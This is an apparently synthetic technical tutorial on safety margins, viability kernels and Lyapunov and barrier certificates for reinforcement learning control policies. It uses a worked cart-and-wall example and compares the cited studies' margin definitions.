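# Scalar safety margins and barrier certificates for reinforcement learning policies

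## Learned policies, safe sets and the difference between stability and safety

A safety margin is a single number that measures how far a controlled system is from danger. It may be the gap between a car and the vehicle ahead, or the angle a walking robot can still tilt before it falls. Engineers have long calculated such margins for controllers they designed by hand. In reinforcement learning, a computer instead tries actions, receives a score for each, and adjusts a control rule until the score is high. The rule is often a neural network with thousands of parameters, and inspecting them seldom reveals how the system will behave in a situation that never came up in training. Two kinds of function from control theory can help. Engineers can use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system settles at a target, and a barrier function to prove that it never enters a forbidden region. A barrier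 function is called a barrier certificate once someone has proved that its conditions hold throughout the region claimed to be safe.

### From policy to closed loop

The state x of a system is the list of quantities that, together with the inputs, determine what happens next. The action u is the controller's input to the system. The dynamics are the law by which the state changes, written as dx/dt = f(x, u) in continuous time or as a step from one sampled state to the next. A policy is the learned rule that maps the state to an action. The system and policy together form the closed loop. Because the policy chooses every action, the starting state alone determines everything that follows if there are no disturbances.

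A small example makes these terms concrete. A cart stands at distance p from a wall, in metres, and moves with velocity v, which is negative when the cart approaches the wall. Its state is the pair (p, v). The action is the acceleration u, and the motor can deliver at most 5 m/s² in either direction, so |u| ≤ 5. The dynamics are

dp/dt = v,  dv/dt = u,

and the safety requirement is p ≥ 0. The policy is

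u = −(p − 1) − 2v.

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the cart towards the point 1 m from the wall, and the second resists motion. If the formula gives more than 5 m/s², the motor delivers 5 m/s². A cart that starts at rest 2 m from the wall approaches its target without overshooting and is within 5 cm of it after five seconds. In practice, a trained network would replace the formula, but every definition below applies to it unchanged.

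### Why a high average reward is not enough

In reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a numerical reward to each step, and the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode, is called the return. Training raises the policy's expected return, which is an average over starting states and chance events. A policy can therefore have an excellent expected return even if it fails disastrously from a few starting states.

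In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies that earn high rewards are also safe. They used CartPole, a standard benchmark in which a cart must keep a pole upright without leaving its track. Each step earns a point until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, so the reward already covers the whole safety requirement. They trained 53 policies in the form of decision trees and tree ensembles, and picked six that averaged at least 490 of 500 possible points. Then they computed, step by step, which states each policy could reach from the entire set of starting states. None of the six passed this safety check for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27.

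A policy can fail this check and still be safe. The method encloses the reachable states in boxes slightly larger than the exact sets, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" one can be a false alarm. Some runs also ran out of memory before finishing. But for two of the six policies, König and colleagues found actual episodes that ended in a violation. One of these policies failed from just 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure. Even if each failure lost all 500 points, the mean return would drop by only 0.00006 of a point, which is far too little to detect during training.

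Safety also doesn't always rise and fall with return when designers work on safety directly. König and colleagues retrained their CartPole policies, starting from the regions where the check had failed. The mean number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the mean return fell from 496 to 423. They suspect the return fell because the retraining episodes ended at step 200, while the return is counted over 500 steps. On a second benchmark, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the safety proofs and the return both improved.

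A common fix is to assign a cost to each violation and cap the expected total. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that such a cap is weaker than a requirement on every step of every run. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, a cap of 0.01 permits one run in a hundred to crash. Only a cap of zero makes the probability of a violation zero, because costs are never negative and so cannot cancel out. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a cap of zero. Even then, the cap applies to the true average over all possible runs, which a finite sample can only estimate.

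### States allowed now and states that can stay safe

A proof about every run needs a statement about sets of states. The simplest is the set allowed now, which contains every state that currently meets the requirement. For the cart, it is all states with p ≥ 0, whatever the velocity. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some states that are safe at present lead to failure whatever the controller does, so membership in this set does not guarantee future safety. For example, a cart 0.6 m from the wall and approaching at 3 m/s is in the set, but under full braking it needs v²/(2 · 5) = 0.9 m to stop. Braking can only delay the impact from 0.20 to 0.25 seconds and lower its speed to 1.7 m/s.

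The viability kernel excludes such states. It is the largest set of states from which some sequence of permitted actions can meet the requirement forever. For the cart, it consists of the states with p ≥ 0 in which the cart either is not approaching the wall or has at least its stopping distance left, p ≥ v²/10. The kernel depends on the cart and its motor, not on any policy. Doubling the braking power would halve the stopping distances and enlarge the kernel.

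Wang and Zhang construct the kernel by repeatedly removing states from the allowed set. Each round keeps only the states from which some action leads, after one step, back into the set left by the previous round. After k rounds, the remaining states are exactly those from which a controller can stay safe for k steps. If the cart holds each acceleration for 0.1 seconds, the state at 0.6 m and −3 m/s remains after two rounds and is removed in the third. Wang and Zhang prove that the shrinking sets converge to the kernel when the allowed set is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the dynamics are continuous. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), the usual algorithms divide the state space into a grid, and at finite resolution they can class unsafe states as safe.

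A set is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted control can keep the state inside. The same theorem of Wang and Zhang shows that the viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant set within the allowed set. A set is forward invariant if the closed loop, with its policy already fixed, never leaves the set once inside, which means that the policy itself chooses controls that keep the state there.

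The states with 0 ≤ p ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ p + v ≤ 2 form a forward invariant set under the cart's policy. The sum p + v changes at the rate v + u = 1 − (p + v), so it always moves towards 1 and cannot leave its interval. At p = 0 the second condition requires v ≥ 0, so the cart is not moving into the wall, and at p = 2 it requires v ≤ 0, so the cart is not moving outwards. The formula never gives more than 3 m/s² in this set, well within the motor's limit. A cart that starts in the set therefore never goes past the wall.

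Outside that set, the policy can crash even from states in the kernel, where a collision is still avoidable. A cart that starts 0.5 m from the wall at −2 m/s has a stopping distance of 0.4 m, so full braking would stop it with 0.1 m to spare. The policy begins with 4.5 m/s², close to full braking, but eases off as the cart slows. After about 0.27 seconds, the cart leaves the kernel, 0.10 m from the wall and still moving at 1.0 m/s. Its distance to the wall is still positive, but no action can now prevent the collision, which happens 0.12 seconds later at 0.7 m/s. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses the term "critical set" for state-action pairs like these, in which the state is inside the kernel but the action leads out of it.

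### Stability without safety, safety without stability

That collision happens under a policy that control engineers would call stable. Stability here means that the system stays close to a target if it starts close, and converges to it over time. The equations don't include the wall, so in them the cart that started at 0.5 m and −2 m/s travels to p = −0.12, turns round and settles at p = 1 as designed. The policy is still unsafe from this start because the real cart hits the wall.

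The cart can also be safe without being stable. If u = 0 and it is rolling away from the wall at 1 m/s, it will never hit the wall, because the set of states with p ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 is forward invariant. It will also never settle at a target position.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the distinction to Leslie Lamport, who introduced the notion of safety for computer programs in 1977. A safety property, such as invariance, requires that bad things do not happen, and a liveness property, such as convergence to a target, requires that good things eventually do. A proof of stability can also prove safety, because a stable system has forward invariant regions around its target. If one of them fits inside the allowed set, the system is safe when it starts in that region. Ames and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive in general, since the Lyapunov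 condition confines the system to ever smaller regions around the target, which safety does not require.

Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "safety" more loosely. Kushwaha and Biron, for example, count both stability and constraint satisfaction as parts of safety. A claim that a learned policy is "safe" may therefore mean only that someone has shown it to be stable, and a stable policy can still drive the cart into a wall.

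### From Lyapunov to learned certificates

The mathematics behind safety certificates is much older than reinforcement learning. In his 1892 doctoral dissertation, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*, Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to establish stability without solving the equations of motion, using a function of the state that decreases along the motion. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo found necessary and sufficient conditions for a set to be invariant, meaning that solutions of a differential equation that start in the set remain in it. His German paper is available in English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024). Others rediscovered his result around 1970, and viability theory later extended the idea to systems with a free input. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004)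 applied a similar idea to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Its certificate is a function whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given set. As with a Lyapunov function, engineers can use it without computing the trajectories. Control barrier functions extend the method to systems whose input is still free by requiring that at every state some permitted action satisfies the barrier condition. Ames and co-workers developed their modern form from work on adaptive cruise control (*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, 2026), and engineers have since used it on walking robots, quadrotors and cars.

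Reinforcement learning adopted Lyapunov functions before barrier functions. The earliest work that Kushwaha and Biron found, by Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto in 2002, let a learning algorithm switch between controllers already verified with Lyapunov functions, so any order of switching was acceptable. By their account, the field has moved since 2017 from methods that use a model of the system to methods that learn from experience alone, and the combination of Lyapunov and barrier functions has been its most active branch since 2022. Their search covered only work that builds such functions into the learning process, so this ranking does not apply to safe reinforcement learning as a whole. The open problems they list include whether a certificate remains valid when a neural network only approximates it, or when the system enters states unlike those in its training data. Systems that have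 many state variables, or whose state sensors can measure only in part, remain the main obstacle for every branch.

### Signs and symbols

Sign conventions for barrier functions vary. Ames and colleagues define a barrier function h as nonnegative on the safe set. Prajna and Jadbabaie make theirs positive on the unsafe region, and Kushwaha and Biron treat h ≤ 0 as safe, so their inequalities are reversed relative to those of Ames and colleagues. From here on, h ≥ 0 means safe.

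Four symbols recur:

- ℓ(x), the constraint margin, is the signed distance, or a similar measure, from the state x to violating a requirement now. A negative value means that the system violates the requirement.
- W(x), the safety value, is the smallest constraint margin that will occur from x on, either under the best possible control or under a named policy.
- V(x), a Lyapunov function, is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along the motion. Many texts on reinforcement learning use the same letter for expected return, which is a different quantity.
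- h(x), a barrier function, is at least zero exactly on the claimed safe set, and a bound on its rate of change prevents the state from leaving.

For the cart, ℓ is the distance p. When p is 0.5 m and the velocity is −2 m/s, the constraint margin is 0.5 m, but the safety value is 0.1 m under the best possible control and −0.12 m under the policy.

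## Choosing what the margin measures

Any of those three numbers could be reported as the cart's safety margin, and some researchers use the term for quantities that are not distances. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance for car racing, the "safety margin function" is a constraint margin that turns negative when the car leaves the track or touches another vehicle. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) use "safety margin" for the number of random actions a policy can tolerate before it loses too much reward. A reported margin is therefore hard to interpret without its definition, its unit and the data or model used to compute it.

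### The distance to a violation now

The constraint margin ℓ(x) is usually a signed distance. It is the distance to the nearest violation if x is a permitted state, and minus the distance to the nearest permitted state if x is in violation. For the cart, ℓ(x) is p, in metres.

Computing this margin requires only the current state and a formula for the requirement. A range sensor on the cart could measure it with no information about the motor or the policy. The margin shows only that the cart has not hit the wall and how much room it has at this instant.

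Some functions used as ℓ carry less information. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses a cost that is zero at every permitted state and positive at states that violate the constraints, so a cart 2 cm from the wall and a cart 2 m from it would both score zero. People can easily label a camera image as a failure or not, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that it is much harder to label every frame with the distance to failure. The output of a network trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump at the boundary between the two classes. Its sign may still be right, but its size no longer measures distance, so an output of 0.4 does not mean 40 cm.

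### The smallest distance still to come

The safety value W(x) replaces the present distance with the smallest one that lies ahead. Under the best possible control,

W(x) = max over controls of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t)) ].

For a cart that is moving towards the wall, the best control is full braking. With u = 5, its velocity and position after t seconds are

v(t) = v + 5t,  p(t) = p + vt + 2.5t².

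The cart stops at t = −v/5, which is a positive time because v is negative. At that moment its distance from the wall is

W = p − v²/5 + v²/10 = p − v²/(2 · 5).

No other control can keep the cart farther from the wall. The acceleration never exceeds 5 m/s², so the position at time t is at most p + vt + 2.5t². At t = −v/5 the cart is therefore at most p − v²/10 from the wall. If the cart is standing still or rolling away, it never has to come closer, so W = p. In *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints*, Fisher and Annaswamy (2024) derive the same stopping distance for a particle in front of a barrier. They rewrite the condition as a limit on velocity, which for the cart is v ≥ −√(10p). This limit describes the same safe states but gives a margin in metres per second.

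The two margins can rank states in opposite orders:

| State | ℓ | W, best control | W, cart's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 m, v = −5 m/s | 2 m | −0.5 m | −0.63 m |
| p = 0.5 m, v = −1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.4 m | 0.23 m |

The first cart's constraint margin is four times the second's. But the first cart needs 2.5 m to stop and has only 2 m, so even under full braking it hits the wall after 0.55 seconds at 2.2 m/s. The second cart can stop with 0.4 m to spare. At first its policy uses only half the available braking, so the cart comes within 0.23 m of the wall, which is closer than necessary but safe.

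In the last two columns, a positive W under the best control shows that some controller can keep the cart safe, while a positive W under a named policy shows that this policy will. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares the states a policy keeps safe during training with those where safety is possible, using an emergency braking task with an obstacle ahead and a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s². After 10 training iterations, the policy crashed from some fast starts where full braking would have prevented a collision. After 10,000 iterations, it was safe from nearly every state where safety was possible.

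Both versions of W are predictions, so they are only as accurate as the model of the motion. For the braking task, Yang and colleagues use the cart's formula with the sign reversed, which gives a stopping distance of 5 m at 10 m/s. The formula assumes continuous motion, but their simulation moves the vehicle in steps of 0.1 seconds, at the speed it had when the step began. Under full braking, the simulated vehicle covers 5.5 m. If it starts 5.2 m from the obstacle, the formula classes it as safe, but it crashes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) computes W with a world model, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. A negative value there means that the robot will fail whatever it does, provided the network predicts correctly.

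The prediction must also extend far enough ahead. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (2024), W is the smallest constraint margin up to a fixed end time. For the cart at 2 m and −5 m/s, a half-second look-ahead gives +0.125 m, because the collision happens just after it ends. Yang and colleagues saw this error in controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. With a short look-ahead, these controllers accepted states from which a crash was already inevitable. The error almost disappeared with a look-ahead of ten steps, or one second.

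W can account for outside forces by assuming the worst case. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, treat control and disturbance as opponents in a game, in which the disturbance can react instantly to the controller's action. If a force can push the cart towards the wall with up to 1 m/s², only 4 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, and W becomes p − v²/8. For the cart at 0.5 m and −1 m/s, that lowers W from 0.4 to 0.375 m. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) interprets such a value as the smallest distance between robot and obstacle that the worst disturbance can force, so a larger value means a safer robot. According to Ganai and colleagues, this approach is too cautious when disturbances are random rather than adversarial. Gain errors and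 delays inside the control loop need separate margins.

Few systems have a formula as simple as the cart's. For the others, engineers can compute W on a grid of states. They start with W = ℓ everywhere and then repeatedly apply the update

W(x) ← min{ ℓ(x), max over actions of W(next state) }

until the numbers settle. Akametalu and colleagues did this for a system with the cart's equations of motion, on a grid of 161 × 161 points. At the same resolution, six state variables would require about 17 trillion points, and Ganai and colleagues report six as the most that anyone has handled in practice with such grids. For larger systems, researchers train a network to approximate W.

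### The score of one recorded run

Some requirements concern the order and timing of events, which a condition on single states cannot express. Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, use the example "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". A yes-or-no check gives the same result for two signals they plot, although one satisfies the requirement comfortably and the other so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail.

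The robustness degree can. Fainekos and Pappas define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any time. The robustness degree of a signal that satisfies the requirement is its distance from the set of signals that violate it. A violating signal gets minus its distance from the set that satisfies it. In practice, engineers compute an estimate from the parts of the formula:

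- A basic condition such as p ≥ 0 scores its signed distance at that moment.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

*Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) applies the same rules to electricity grids. A run with a score above zero satisfied the requirement, and one with a score below zero did not. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) states both implications only for strict inequalities, because a run that scores exactly zero may or may not satisfy the requirement.

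For "always p ≥ 0" on a run of T seconds, the robustness is

ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of p(t).

Under its policy, the cart that starts at 0.5 m and −1 m/s scores 0.23 m. Now add a second requirement, that the cart never approach the wall faster than 1.1 m/s. The robustness of "always p ≥ 0 and always v ≥ −1.1" is

ρ = min{ min over t of p(t), min over t of (v(t) + 1.1) }.

The cart is fastest at the start, at 1 m/s, so the second term is 0.1 and the whole run scores 0.1. But this score depends on comparing metres with metres per second. With speeds in km/h, the second term would be 0.36, and the score would rise to 0.23 although the run had not changed. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) normalises the signals to avoid this problem. It also replaces the minimum with averages, so that a run scores higher if it satisfies the requirement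 by a wide margin for most of its length. However, an average can exceed the smallest gap, and then the run is not guaranteed to withstand a disturbance as large as its score.

A robustness score applies to one run. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), for example, scores two robot movements under the same requirement, giving 0.1 to one and −0.05 to the other, which enters a forbidden region. Two runs under one policy also get separate scores. A five-second run of the cart from rest at 2 m scores 1.04 m for "always p ≥ 0", and a simulated run from 0.5 m and −2 m/s scores −0.12 m. For this requirement, the score equals the policy's safety value at the starting state if nothing random happens and the recording includes the closest approach.

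One run can support a claim about nearby runs if a model limits how far they drift from it. Suppose the cart starts within 5 cm and 5 cm/s of the recorded run's starting state, 0.5 m and −1 m/s. By the closed-loop equations, its position always stays within 6.1 cm of the recorded run. The recorded run stayed at least 23 cm from the wall, so every run in this group stays at least 16 cm from it. Fainekos and Pappas give the general rule that any signal satisfies the requirement if its distance from a recorded signal stays below the recorded signal's robustness. They use a similar argument for the gaps between samples. The cart never moves faster than 1 m/s on this run, so at ten samples a second it travels at most 10 cm between samples, which is too little to reach the wall.

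A run can also have slack in time. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) contrasts the spatial score with time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. From rest at 2 m, the cart comes within 5 cm of its target after about 4.7 seconds. With a six-second deadline, it would have about 1.3 seconds to spare, which a distance score would not show.

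### The number of random actions a policy can absorb

The criticality margin of Grushin and colleagues starts from reward and needs no formula for danger. Its basis is true criticality, the reward that a policy can expect to lose if n random actions replace its own from time t onwards:

c(t, n) = E[R with the policy throughout] − E[R with n random actions, then the policy].

Here R is the discounted reward, which weights a reward k steps ahead by 0.99^k. Each random action is drawn uniformly from all available actions, so it sometimes matches the policy's choice. For a tolerance ζ, the margin is the largest n for which every number of random actions up to n reduces R by no more than ζ on average.

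To estimate c, Grushin and colleagues save the state of a simulator, run it forward with different random actions, and average the losses. They repeat this at least ten times, until the estimate is within 0.2 of the true value with 95% confidence. This is too slow to use during operation, so they look for a proxy, a quick measurement that tends to rise and fall with true criticality. One agent, trained with the APE-X algorithm, predicts the discounted reward of each action, and its proxy is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. The other, trained with A3C, assigns a probability to each action, and its proxy is the gap between the largest and smallest log probabilities. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters a lot.

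They tested both agents on two Atari games, the table-tennis game Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. For each combination of agent and game, they took one moment from each of 1,000 episodes and measured the proxy and the losses from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They sampled half of the moments at random and chose the other half to cover the range of proxy values more evenly, because high values are rare in ordinary play. For each proxy value and number of random actions, they then estimated a level that the average loss stays below in 95% of situations. This produced a lookup table that gives a margin for the current proxy value and the chosen tolerance. Collecting the data took about a week on one desktop-class machine.

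Grushin and colleagues checked the 95% levels on 200 held-out moments, and the levels held in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent, the game and n. This is good agreement overall, but it pools all proxy values. They roughly calculate that errors of 8 to 10 percentage points are possible for a single proxy value.

They also computed margins shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed in 100 episodes of Beamrider. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), their earlier two-page paper, gives the same figures:

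| Agent | Tolerance ζ | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

For A3C, the margin was already well below average four steps before the loss. For APE-X it was about average at that point, so it gave a warning only in the last two steps.

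Just before the ship's destruction, the proxy was among its highest 5% of values in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. A proxy unrelated to danger would be that high in about 5% of cases. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. This assumes a supervisor could still save the ship one step before its destruction, which they did not test. An alarm set at that threshold would have missed 78% of the APE-X agent's losses.

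Even a perfectly measured criticality margin would differ from a safety value, as the cart example shows. Suppose a crash costs one point, nothing else affects the reward, and there is no discounting. Each action lasts 0.1 seconds and accelerates the cart at 5 m/s² towards the wall or away from it. The policy always brakes fully when the cart is approaching the wall. The cart starts at 0.5 m and −1 m/s. One random action cannot cause a crash. Two random actions cause a crash only if both accelerate the cart towards the wall, which happens one time in four, so the expected loss is 0.25 points. With three, the expected loss is 0.375 points. At a tolerance of 0.3, the margin is therefore two random actions, even though two actions towards the wall make a crash unavoidable by lowering W from 0.4 m to 0.15 m and then to −0.2 m.

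The 95% confidence does not remove this risk, because it refers to how often the average loss stays within the tolerance across situations with similar proxy values. In the cart example, the average loss is certain to be within the tolerance, yet a quarter of the runs end in a crash. Grushin and colleagues considered replacing the policy's choice with the action it rates worst. They decided against this because a flawed policy may be wrong about which action is worst, and the test would then underestimate the danger.

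Lost reward can also be a misleading measure of danger when a crash is already certain. Starting at 2 m and −5 m/s, the cart hits the wall whatever it does. Random actions then lose no additional reward, so true criticality is zero and the margin is unlimited, even though W is −0.5 m. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for agents whose own mistakes lead to their destruction. They argue that the proxy is usually high anyway, because the agent learned from similar situations in which its choice did matter. The low margins just before the ship's destruction support this argument, but they are low because the proxy differs from the true criticality it is supposed to estimate. Conversely, a policy can lose reward without any danger, for instance if random actions only delay a cart that earns points for reaching its target quickly.

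The last column below gives each margin for the cart at 0.5 m and −1 m/s.

| Question | Margin | What it requires | Cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system meet the requirement now, and with how much room? | Constraint margin ℓ | Current state and a formula for the requirement | 0.5 m |
| Can any controller keep it safe from here? | Safety value W, best control | Also a model of the motion and the limits on control | 0.4 m |
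| Will this policy keep it safe from here? | Safety value W, named policy | Also the policy | 0.23 m |
| Did this run meet the requirement, and how narrowly? | Robustness degree ρ | A recording and a formal requirement | 0.23 m for "always p ≥ 0" |
| How many random actions can the policy absorb before it loses too much expected reward? | Criticality margin | A reward, a tolerance and a simulator, plus a proxy for use during operation | 2 actions, with the braking policy and a tolerance of 0.3 points |

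## Proving that a fixed policy stays safe

The cart's safety value of 0.23 m applies to one starting state, and finding it meant following the whole run. A policy can start from infinitely many states, so nobody can check them all this way. A Lyapunov or barrier function lets engineers check a condition at each state instead of following each run. If the condition holds throughout a suitable region, every run that starts in the certified part of that region stays safe.

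Once the policy is fixed, the closed loop has the form dx/dt = f(x), and f includes the policy. Along the motion, a smooth function h changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x),

where the gradient ∇h lists how steeply h changes with each state variable. This rate depends only on the current state. The continuous-time proofs below assume that f is locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, f changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. Each start then has exactly one future. The cart's policy meets this assumption even where the motor reaches its limit. A decision tree, which jumps from one action to another, generally does not.

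### Lyapunov functions and their sublevel sets

A Lyapunov function V needs to meet its conditions only on a region D around the target state x*. Both V and dV/dt are zero at x*, and at every other state in D, V > 0 and dV/dt < 0.

A sublevel set contains the states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c. If this set is closed and bounded and lies in the interior of D, it is forward invariant. The proof is by contradiction:

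1. Suppose a run starts in the set and later leaves it. Let t₁ be the last moment before it first leaves.
2. The set is closed, so the state is still in it at t₁.
3. The set lies in the interior of D, so the state remains in D for a short time after t₁.
4. V cannot rise in D, so V is still at most c during that time. The state has therefore not left the set, which contradicts the choice of t₁.

The same argument works for every smaller value of c, so the smaller sublevel sets are also forward invariant. The argument requires only that V never increases. Because V strictly decreases, the state also converges to the target.

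For the cart, let e = p − 1 be its position relative to the target. While the motor is within its limit, the closed loop is

de/dt = v,  dv/dt = −e − 2v.

A suitable Lyapunov function is

V = 1.5e² + ev + 0.5v² = e² + 0.5(e + v)².

The second form shows that V is zero only when the cart stands still at its target. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = (3e + v)v + (e + v)(−e − 2v) = −(e² + v²),

which is negative everywhere else.

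At the wall, e = −1 and V has a minimum of 1, reached only when v = 1 m/s. The largest sublevel set that does not cross the wall is therefore V ≤ 1. It touches the wall only at that state, where the cart is moving away from the wall.

The calculation also has to account for the motor's limit of 5 m/s². If we write the policy as u = e − 2(e + v), the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives |u| ≤ 3√V, so the policy never commands an acceleration above 3 m/s² on the set V ≤ 1. Every run that starts with V ≤ 1 therefore avoids the wall and settles 1 m from it. For a cart that starts at rest, this covers all positions from 0.18 m to 1.82 m.

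### From Lyapunov functions to barrier functions

Subtracting V from a constant turns a Lyapunov function into a barrier function. With h = c − V, the sublevel set V ≤ c becomes the set h ≥ 0, and dh/dt = −dV/dt is never negative. For the cart, h = 1 − V is a barrier certificate with

dh/dt = e² + v² ≥ 0.

The original barrier condition requires dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the region D. Invariance follows from the Lyapunov proof with the signs reversed. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier function doesn't need a target, so h may have no single highest point, and the state may keep moving within the safe set forever.

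The original condition, dh/dt ≥ 0, is stricter than safety requires. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* with the system dx/dt = −x and the safe set x ≥ 0. A state that starts at x = 1 decays towards zero and never becomes negative, so the system is safe. But any h that is zero at the boundary x = 0 and positive inside the set violates the condition, because h starts positive and approaches zero along this run, so it must fall at some point.

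The example depends on requiring h to be positive inside the set. A function that is zero for x ≥ 0 and −x² for x < 0 does satisfy the original condition. But it has the same value at every safe state, so it cannot show how close the state is to the boundary.

### Letting the barrier value fall

The later condition permits h to fall, but limits how fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) calls such a function "extended class K", where "extended" means that α is also defined for negative values of h. In the example of Lyu and colleagues, h = x now satisfies the condition with α(h) = h, because dh/dt = −x = −h.

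To prove that the set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant, assume the condition holds on an open region D containing the set. Suppose a run leaves the set. Just after it leaves, the state is still in D and h is negative. To get from zero to a negative value, h must fall at some moment when it is already below zero. But α(h) is negative there, so the condition requires dh/dt > 0. This is a contradiction, so no run leaves the set.

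When α(h) = λh for a constant λ > 0, the condition also limits how quickly h can approach zero. Multiplying h by e^(λt) gives

d/dt [e^(λt) h] = e^(λt) (dh/dt + λh) ≥ 0,

and therefore

h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−λt) h(x(0)).

Kong, He and colleagues (2013) use this argument with the opposite sign convention in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*. Lyu and colleagues credit them with the first version of the later condition, although Ames and colleagues trace the special case α(h) = h to earlier work in viability theory. A fixed λ also makes a certificate easier to find, because any weighted average of two functions that satisfy the conditions also satisfies them. This lets engineers use efficient convex optimisation methods.

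If h is the cart's distance p from the wall, the condition dh/dt ≥ −λh becomes v ≥ −λp, so α limits how fast the cart may approach the wall. If λ is 1 per second, a cart 0.5 m away may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and a cart 0.1 m away at up to 0.1 m/s. Under the original condition, the cart could never approach the wall. A larger λ allows faster approaches, but the guaranteed lower bound on h then shrinks faster. For a fixed policy, λ affects only the proof, but a safety filter uses the same inequality to correct actions, so there λ also affects the motion.

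### Why checking the boundary can fail

Checking that dh/dt ≥ 0 only where h = 0 does not prove that a run stays in the set, even though a run has to cross that boundary to leave. Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, notes that Prajna and Jadbabaie's original paper included this unsound condition.

Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, give a counterexample with dx/dt = −1 and h = x³. The state moves left at constant speed and crosses x = 0, but the check still succeeds because dh/dt = −3x² is zero there. Since h is flat at x = 0, its rate of change at that point is zero whichever way the state moves.

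Several conditions close this gap. Nagumo's theorem applies if the gradient of h is nonzero everywhere on the boundary. Liu instead requires dh/dt to be strictly positive there. The later condition on an open region also works, because it covers states just outside the set and requires h to rise at them. In the counterexample, h keeps falling at those states.

Checking the later condition only inside the set would miss the problem. For x ≥ 0, the counterexample satisfies dh/dt = −3h^(2/3), so the inequality holds with α(h) = 3h^(2/3). The state still leaves the set, even though this α is increasing and zero at zero, as the definition requires.

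Requiring h to rise outside the safe set also makes the set locally asymptotically stable, according to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). A state that starts slightly outside the set therefore moves back towards it, though not necessarily towards any particular point in it.

Safety alone doesn't require this attraction. Under dx/dt = x, a state that starts at x ≥ 0 stays there, although every positive state grows without bound. A state that starts just below zero moves away from the safe set, so h = x cannot satisfy the later condition with an increasing α. Konda and colleagues show that invariance still follows if α is any locally Lipschitz function with α(0) ≤ 0 and the inequality holds across the whole domain. In this example, α(h) = −h works.

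### Policies that act in steps

A trained policy usually runs on a computer that reads the state at fixed intervals and holds each action until the next reading. Kushwaha and Biron accordingly treat the states in a reinforcement learning problem as samples of a continuous motion. For such a policy, the barrier condition compares one sample with the next:

h(next) ≥ (1 − a) h(now), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

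If h starts at zero or above, it is at least (1 − a)^k h(start) after k steps, which is never negative. The number a is the largest fraction of h that a single step may remove. At a = 0, h cannot decrease, as in the original condition. At a = 1, the next value only has to be nonnegative. Liu points out that this weakest version is enough for invariance if it holds at every state in the safe set. With a above 1, the condition would allow h to become negative.

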